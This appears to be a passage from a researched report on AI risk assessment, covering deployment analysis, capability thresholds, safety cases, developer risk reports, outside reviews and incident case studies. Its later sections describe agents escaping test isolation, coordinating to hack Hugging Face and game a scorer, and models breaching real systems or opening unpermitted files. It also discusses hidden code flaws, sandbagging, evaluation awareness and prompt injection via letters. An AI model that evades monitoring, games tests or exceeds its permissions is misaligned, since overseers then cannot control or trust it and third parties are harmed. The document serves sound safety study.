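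When M is used inside its developer, every step is open, and the consequences could be serious because the agent might work on the next model or on the software that monitors M. Developers' published risk reports cover this kind of use. An obvious change is to stop M from merging its own code. With 10,000 tasks a year, as at company C, M would be expected to try to hide a flaw five times. All five flaws could go live if M can merge its own updates, compared with an average of 1.5 if reviewers have to approve them.

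Withdrawing permissions can't eliminate this risk, because the flaw would be in the code and writing code is the agent's job. The developer can still withdraw M's permission to change its own monitoring. Flaws there are more dangerous because one hidden flaw could make all the later ones harder to find. The main missing evidence is how well the developer's reviewers find flaws in long, complicated research code. The developer would also need to know whether M behaves differently when it works on software that affects its own supervision.

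At the benefits agency, M may open, change, delete and email any of the two million files. The agency could instead give it access only to the file of the person whose letter it is answering. A hidden instruction in a letter would then expose only that person's file. The agency could also let M archive files but not delete them, and have it send replies only to the address already on file. If software enforces these limits, they prevent mass theft and permanent deletion through M.

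A fraudster could still ask M to change somebody's address and then wait for the next letter. M must be able to change addresses, so the agency would have to confirm each change with the person in some other way. The agency also lacks evidence about how often M follows hidden instructions in letters, how often staff notice a wrong change, and how quickly it could restore damaged records. M's rate of 1 in 2,000 comes from coding tasks, so it's little help in estimating any of these.

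M has the same test scores in all three settings, but the open steps and the useful remedies differ. The ranking could also change with the threat. The chat assistant has the fewest open steps on the sabotage pathway, but it might be the riskiest of the three for misuse, because criminals looking for advice can reach it far more easily than they can reach an agent inside a company or a government office.

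### Is safety a property of a model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people usually can't judge whether a model is safe without specifying a context. *AI safety is not a model property*, which they published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, uses phishing as an example. A phishing email may look like any other work email about a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked web page, which the attacker never shows the model. So a developer could only stop a model from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse mostly belong outside the model, such as in the software that scans incoming email.

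Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim in two ways. Some material, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce it. The essay is also mainly about misuse, and they think their argument applies to many accidents and other failures, but less strongly.

McDermid and colleagues reach a similar view from the history of engineering. They use "downstream safety" for the traditional practice of assessing a product where people will use it, and "upstream safety" for work on the general abilities of AI models. A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force because it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance staff, so the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

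McDermid and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a Google DeepMind threshold for models that can acquire resources and run more copies of themselves. A model could use this ability to cause harm, make pictures of cats, or search for biological signs of cancer. They argue that nobody can assess the benefit or the risk without knowing the application.

Some engineering standards allow a part to be assessed separately from its use. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric car's motor. A car might have a motor at each wheel, or one at each front wheel and another on the rear axle, or motors only at the back. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complicated than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

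*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their blanket claim that safety is not a model property. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes skill.

Scale is a good reason to build some defences into the model. If 50,000 organisations use a model that often follows hidden instructions, it's far more efficient for the developer to reduce that tendency once than for each organisation to develop its own workaround, especially since many won't have a security team. Organisations that do analyse their own deployments also need test results for the model, such as how often it follows hidden instructions.

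The case is even stronger for open weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and connect the model to whatever tools they like. The developer can't withdraw a permission or block a user later, so its best chance to prevent harm is before release, when it doesn't yet know how the model will be deployed. It therefore has to test the model with good tools, no refusals and a user who wants to do harm.

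Narayanan and Kapoor would assess an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other technology. On this basis, they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent. They made the first judgement long before models could break into AISI's hardened network, so someone would have to repeat the comparison for a current model.

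Their phishing example also depends on the model seeing only a small part of the attack. An agent that chooses the targets, writes the emails and builds the fake login page has much more evidence of what the user is doing. An attacker could split these jobs among several accounts, so refusals wouldn't stop everyone. But the extra work would slow some attackers down.

Much of the dispute comes from treating "this model is safe" as one claim. If a model can't cause a particular harm even with good tools and a determined user, its developer can reasonably call it safe with respect to that harm in every setting. Once a model can cause the harm, the risk depends on who can use it, what it can access and who is monitoring it. As models become more capable, the deployment context therefore matters for more kinds of harm.

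### When an analysis no longer fits

In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues described five "abstraction traps" in research on fairness in machine learning. People fall into them when they study a technical system without enough of the society around it. The benefits agency could fall into all five:

- **Framing.** The analyst studies M's decisions but not the officials who approve them.
- **Portability.** The agency reuses the developer's analysis of M as a coding agent, although strangers couldn't send letters to that agent.
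- **Formalism.** The analyst counts wrongly changed files as if they were all equal, although a misspelt name and a stopped payment have very different effects.
- **Ripple effects.** M works well for a year, so the agency cuts the team that used to answer letters, and nobody can take over when M fails.
- **Solutionism.** Nobody asks whether a clearer form would solve the problem without an agent.

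The portability trap is especially easy to fall into because copying a finished analysis takes almost no effort. Parts of the analysis may still be useful, such as the results on what M can do. The agency should be much more careful with conclusions that depend on the developer's reviewers, data or permissions.

An analysis that was correct at first can go out of date. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers have traditionally scrutinized the decision to deploy a product more than later updates. This approach is poorly suited to AI models because developers change them quickly and users can adapt them after release.

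Suppose the agency gives M a seemingly harmless web search tool a few months after the assessment. M could then send private details to an outside site by putting them in a search or a web address, even though it still can't email anyone except the person whose file is open. The original analysis allowed M to read private files because M had no such way to send them out.

The agency doesn't have to start again after every change. What it has to redo depends on what changed:

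| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A newer model replaces M | Tests of capability and propensity |
| M gets a new tool or permission | Every pathway that could combine it with M's existing access |
| The agency runs more copies | The expected number of failures, and whether staff can still check the work |
| A new group of people can write to M | The estimate of hidden instructions and other attacks |
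| M gets access to medical records | The estimate of how severe a leak would be |

Stix and colleagues make a more general argument about repeated changes. They imagine a future system with enough ability and access to cause a large-scale loss of control if it malfunctions. Because its abilities, tools and surroundings keep changing, they compare each deployment to a roll of the dice and think such a malfunction would probably happen eventually.

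Whether repeated deployment eventually leads to disaster depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total stays below 2%. So disaster isn't inevitable, but safeguards would have to keep reducing the risk faster than new abilities and permissions add to it.

Stix and colleagues recommend that organisations using today's systems repeat their checklist at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes. But the employee who turns on web search may think of it as a minor setting and not realise that the risk has changed. The agency could configure its software to block any new tool until the person responsible for the analysis has approved it.

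## Written risk assessments for particular models

The benefits agency can analyse its own deployment because it knows what model M can reach and who writes to it. But M's developer has to make the release decision before most customers have found a use for the model. Developers therefore write assessments of particular models that combine general arguments, pathways, test results and assumptions about how people will use them.

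### One analysis for many models

Reanalysing every pathway for each new model would be slow, and new models now arrive every few months. Most developers instead analyse a pathway once to work out which capabilities a model would need for it to succeed. They set a capability threshold at that level and promise to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches it. They then only have to test each new model against the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of twelve developers' policies, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

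Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then looking for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm through each one. One example of a capability threshold is OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before release. At the next threshold, "Critical", it also needs them during development.

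The fixed 2021 baseline is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every model could seem to add only a little risk, and none might ever reach the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

A capability threshold saves repeated work and commits the developer before it has a finished model that it badly wants to sell. But someone who reads that a model is "below the threshold" can't see which pathway to harm the threshold assumes. For example, a developer might set a threshold on the assumption that criminals can't buy a certain piece of equipment. If the equipment becomes cheap, the same model is more dangerous, although its score hasn't changed. The threshold also leaves out what the model tends to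 do and which permissions customers give it.

People can disagree about whether the same test results meet a threshold that uses words such as "meaningful", and developers can change the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists two thresholds that the company had updated since its previous report in February, one for automating AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

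### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasoning that a threshold's yes-or-no result leaves out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each one is specific enough to support with evidence. Because the context is part of the claim, an argument that M is safe as a chat assistant without tools doesn't cover M at the benefits agency.

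Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use safety cases. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, adapted the method to cyberattacks. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the institute now called AISI. Its template helps a developer argue that a model isn't skilled enough to add an unacceptable cyber risk:

1. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
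2. The developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In one, the model helps somebody without technical expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. The developer chooses proxy tasks that stand in for this skill, such as capture-the-flag challenges.
4. Testers try the model on these tasks in several ways, which may include trials with people, and check that it doesn't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

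Each step depends on a further claim. The list of risk models has to be complete enough, the tasks have to resemble real attacks, and the testers have to get the model's best performance. In the template, the developer writes out these claims, along with "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. This improves on a score alone because a critic can challenge a specific claim.

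Nobody can list the risk models for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer promises to monitor the model after release, revise the safety case if something new appears, and respond effectively. That promise provides much less assurance for a model with open weights.

Goemans and colleagues chose to argue from inability because it was the simplest and best-understood argument, and developers were already relying on it. They also suggested starting with the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. But a model that passes the easy scenarios may or may not manage harder ones, so the developer has to keep moving to harder scenarios until none are left.

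In cyber security, developers can hardly argue any longer that their models are too weak to be dangerous. Two models took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run, so the developer of a similar model can't plausibly claim that it lacks the skill. As with scheming, the developer then has to rely on safeguards and on evidence about the model's propensities.

### Anthropic's reports on sabotage

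Anthropic's assessments changed in a similar way in less than a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It examined nine pathways, covering use inside Anthropic and by customers, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

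Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, first set out what Anthropic expected of the model based on its experience with earlier models and the way it trained this one. It then reported that Anthropic's alignment tests had found no dangerous, coherent goals. Finally, it argued that the model couldn't undermine those tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This is an argument from inability, so it weakens as models become more reliable.

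The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report now makes a narrower claim about inability, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (what a model can do unnoticed). Most of the argument depends instead on how likely different kinds of misalignment are and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

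| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's estimate | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The last row is the most important. Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards against a model that is misaligned throughout, so it depends heavily on such a model being very unlikely. It offers four kinds of evidence for this:

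- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes that people designed to produce misalignment
- the specific training that these models went through
- its alignment tests

Anthropic thinks the first and last each make severe, pervasive misalignment "unlikely", while the other two each make it only "somewhat unlikely". It combines all four to conclude that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

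Several pieces of weak evidence can support a strong conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model half the time. If the checks are independent, all four would miss it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), but if they all share the same blind spot, all four would miss it half the time. Evaluation awareness is an obvious candidate for a shared blind spot, at least for checks based on the model's behavior.

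Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the report's limitations. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. The models may also understand Anthropic's monitoring better than expected. If so, both of the table's estimates for pervasive misalignment are too optimistic for the same reason.

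Anthropic's argument about safeguards depends on how people use its models. The company considers a catastrophe less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. It also distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones. Automated monitoring that examines a model's work afterwards can help while the damage can still be undone. Preventing permanent damage requires a safeguard that acts beforehand, such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), a review of each code change, or software that blocks certain actions.

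Anthropic deals separately with "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. No single task would look alarming, so blocking individual actions wouldn't help much.

These assumptions make the report a poor guide for the benefits agency. The agency's main dangers are letters from strangers and leaked personal records, which have little to do with whether a model sabotages an AI company's research.

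Anthropic also explicitly claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. The rest of the assessment depends on this claim, so stating it openly is useful because critics can then identify missing pathways. The report includes a review by Claude. Claude may well spot a gap in the reasoning, but its approval is hardly independent when the report is about models from the same family.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in its previous report to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. One of Anthropic's assumptions about safeguards had also turned out to be false. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, which led Anthropic to revise its February verdict on the risk from those weapons.

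The report came out about a month after the date it covers. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, is more up to date. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, also rated the risk from misalignment as low. But a card about one release is less suited to examining a company's internal use of all its models, which Anthropic considers more dangerous than external use.

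### Making the case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing frontier training. The assessment would then come earlier than in Anthropic's report, which covers models that already exist. Goemans and colleagues had expected safety cases for more capable systems to eventually inform decisions about whether to start or continue training.

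An earlier decision makes sense if a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold already requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy the model.

Nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained yet. The developer could test the latest partly trained version and forecast how much more capable it will become. It could also show that an agent in training has no route to the internet. Arguing that the model is unable to cause harm would be especially weak here, because further training is meant to make it more capable. The developer would have to rely mostly on containment, which people can inspect in advance. Much would also depend on who has to accept the case, since a company that approves its own argument might write more down but make the same decision.

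### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Under Measure 3.3 of the code, signatories commit to modeling each systemic risk they identify, using methods that are at least state of the art. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, they commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, which should prevent them from running out of thresholds.

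The developer still decides where to set the tiers. "State of the art" is also hard to apply because specialists don't agree on which kind of model suits which risk, as Jackson and colleagues found at their workshop. A signatory could choose a SaferAI-style calculation, a fault tree or STPA, and might focus on quite different problems depending on the choice.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since precise commitments are easier to violate.

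Two large developers now have separate documents for legal purposes. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework for the European and Californian rules, and kept the internal practices that go beyond those rules in its main policy. The legal framework covers OpenAI's released models. In some cases it also covers internal use, but only for risks that come from getting around oversight.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange about Anthropic's equivalent document. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies, objected that it contains nothing binding about internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's legal commitments are weakest for the kind of use that its own risk report treats as most likely to end in catastrophe.

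### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

The median score for risk identification, which includes risk modelling, was 16%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion in that group would have scored 47%. Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, a criterion in the risk analysis and evaluation group.

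These scores measure what companies have promised, which may differ from what they do. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria build on an earlier proposal by one of the evaluators. Even so, a company that combined its competitors' best practices across all 65 criteria would have scored 54%, three times the median, so inexperience with a new technology can't fully explain the low scores.

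Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the 2026 version as relying on flexibility and strong arguments, with few firm commitments. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least ask whether Anthropic had kept a promise, but now they have to judge whether the argument in a risk report is good, often without seeing all the evidence.

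### Can developers assess themselves?

Developers know far more about their models than anybody else, and they have strong reasons to make the risk look small. When METR published its findings about Anthropic in November 2026, the company was about to sell shares to the public. Yet Anthropic had raised its own risk rating and disclosed that its filters were off, so a self-assessment can include facts that reflect badly on the developer. Outside reviewers are most useful for finding what a developer has left out or presented too favourably.

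METR's early reviews mostly supported Anthropic. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the full report and agreed with its conclusion. Anthropic (2025) had removed some passages from the public version because they might help people misuse AI or were commercially sensitive, and it asked METR to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

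The next review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was harsher. It concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported the claim that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. The review criticised the argument and did not find that the models were dangerous, but the criticism is serious because a safety case consists of an argument.

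METR then reviewed two parts of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

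The other part concerned AI that speeds up AI research, where METR had much better access. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

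*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions of the August report, which left different impressions of the speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

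The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance. METR's own estimate, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Data like these can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" presented a very uncertain estimate as a reassuring answer, which is easy to do when a threshold allows only a yes or no answer. Ajeya Cotra, whose story about Alex appeared among DeepMind's ten threat models and who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

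Members of the public can't check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

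The second reason has some merit, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the risk METR was investigating. But only people who have seen the redacted evidence can tell whether the reason applies to all of it. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least shows readers where they have to take its word.

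Earlier in the year, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of reviewing a document written by a developer. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment examined one company in more depth, but METR could show readers much less of the evidence.

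Outside reviewers also have limited independence and time. METR accepts no payment for this work, but AI companies provide the access and computing credit it needs. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

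David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in 2026. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that new rules wouldn't be sufficient without a change of culture.

Even a small outside team can help uncover incidents before it has reached any conclusions. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while collecting material to share with METR, the company came across transcripts its search had missed and found a fourth case in them.

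## Checking threat models against incidents

The catastrophes in the general arguments haven't happened, so analysts have to check threat models against near misses and smaller events. Companies often discover these late, report them selectively and struggle to trace them. Much of the evidence comes to light haphazardly, as Anthropic's fourth break-in did.

### What an incident can confirm

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about how likely one is. Suppose one analyst puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 10%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95% if the first is right and 59% if the second is, so five such years would barely help to settle the argument. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious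 harm.

Near misses are more frequent than completed incidents. If the last two steps of a pathway each succeed one time in ten, about 100 events should get through the earlier steps for each one that reaches the end. Counting those events tests the early steps but leaves almost as much uncertainty about the last two, where most of the harm occurs.

Even counts of incidents are unreliable, because an incident can be attributed to the wrong cause. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack. If OpenAI had never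 made the connection, people might have recorded the attack as misuse by an unknown criminal and counted it as evidence for the wrong general argument.

Incident databases can also count one event twice. The OECD has two records of the same break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), with summaries written by AI. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that disclosures by two laboratories in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry.

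Matching a threat model to an incident is too easy in hindsight, because a claim as broad as "capable systems may do harm" fits every incident. Analysts learn more by asking which general argument an incident fits, which steps someone had described beforehand, and which assumption about the setting was false.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into and spy on about 30 organisations. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions.

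This was misuse, but the group, like a state with a weapons programme, already had the skills it needed. AI gave it labour, which fits Google DeepMind's conclusion eight months earlier that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale.

The campaign fits SaferAI's estimates less well, because the simulated experts' answers suggested that AI might hinder a highly capable state's spies. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, which suggests it wasn't mostly slowing them down. However, Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so people had to check its work.

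The assumption that an attack of this kind needs skilled people at every stage was false. A threat model that estimates the number of attacks from a hacking team's working hours, as SaferAI's ransomware model partly does, will give too low a figure if each person can supervise several attacks at once.

Nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that the company had left out the technical details they needed to check its account. Anthropic could at least see how the group was using its model. If the group had downloaded an open model and run it on its own computers, no developer would have had records of how the group used it.

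### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

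Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

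The investigation, by two METR researchers and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly assumed that a scorer would also check how they got the answer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that scorer. Early accounts had given a simpler motive, with Fortune (2026) reporting that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test.

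OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names looking up solutions as a primary driver, but also describes how reasoning about the scorer led the agents to continue. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved beforehand. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task had to give up or cheat.

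Instrumental convergence is the general argument that fits best. Passwords, administrator privileges and help from other agents were useful for cheating on many different tasks, and OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own task to gain access for the group. This is a much better example of a system seeking power than any that Hadshar found in 2023. But the agents sought access in order to pass a test, which is very different from the long-term aims in the arguments about human extinction.

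Researchers had described several of the steps in advance, including reward hacking and how it can spread into other misbehaviour. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one of the training runs for the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it.

Mylius had also imagined a similar management failure, in which staff notice a problem but let the agent keep running. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, the security team took the shared service offline and fixed some of its weaknesses, but the leaders in charge didn't realise how significant the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning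 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Cooperation between agents was harder to anticipate, because most attack chains describe a single intruder. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small share found the board. But of the 533 that were active there before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Testing one agent in isolation and multiplying its failure rate by the number of copies would have missed this effect.

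Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, to gather information for the other agents. That is hard to explain if each agent is only trying to maximise its own reward. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating came from training in which agents worked together on shared tasks. The false assumption about the setting was that separate runs were isolated from each other, when they all relied on the same service.

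### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in all. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

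| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
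| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The newest of the three models behaved best, which Anthropic finds mildly encouraging. But the models had different tasks and encountered different evidence, so this is a poor comparison.

Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, doesn't show how often these models attack real systems when they come across them. To estimate that, Anthropic would also have to count the runs in which a model found a real system and left it alone. The original search also missed the fourth case.

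These incidents fit Google DeepMind's category of mistakes at least as well as its category of misalignment. The models did what the test asked, but in a place where nobody wanted them to do it. They mistook the real world for a test, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise a real test. Telling a model that nothing around it is real may therefore itself be risky, because if that turns out to be false, the model has less reason to stop.

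### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was able to open them even though it didn't have permission.

Instrumental convergence could explain why the agent opened files marked as non-public, but so could an ordinary mistake about which files were public. To tell which, an analyst would need the agent's instructions and the reasoning it wrote just before opening the files. After Operator's unauthorised purchase, it was foreseeable that an agent might act without permission. It was wrong to assume that marking files as non-public would keep an agent out.

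A deployment analysis usually covers the organisation that runs an agent, but the files in this incident belonged to somebody else. A health service that uses no AI still needs to include other people's agents in its threat model. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack, advising organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or proceed one step at a time.

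### When a test is also a deployment

OpenAI and Anthropic both assumed that their hacking tests could have no real-world effects. Once the agents reached the internet, the tests were in effect unusually dangerous live deployments. OpenAI was running a huge number of copies of a highly capable unreleased model on tasks that required hacking. Some agents could work for days, and the safeguards that block dangerous requests were off. A company would have to do a great deal of analysis before giving customers the same arrangement.

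Testers have good reason to switch off some safeguards, because they learn little about what a model can do if it refuses every task. Monitoring doesn't interfere with the measurement in the same way. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors with the incident in mind.

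Anthropic also now considers a capable agent a threat even in an environment with no sensitive information, such as a network of invented companies. The agent may find a way out, or someone may have left one open, as happened in Anthropic's case.

A leaky test can also make a model look more capable than it is. If the agents had submitted their answers, ExploitGym would have scored cheating as hacking skill. Containment also matters for safety cases about training, which would have to cover shared services as well as the sandbox.

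Better isolation wouldn't prevent every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's own misconfigured tests with one run by AISI, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions in that test too. Testers sometimes need to give a model real access to make a test realistic, so they have to decide in advance what the model may do with it and who will stop the model if it goes further.

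### Dangerous tendencies or poor security?

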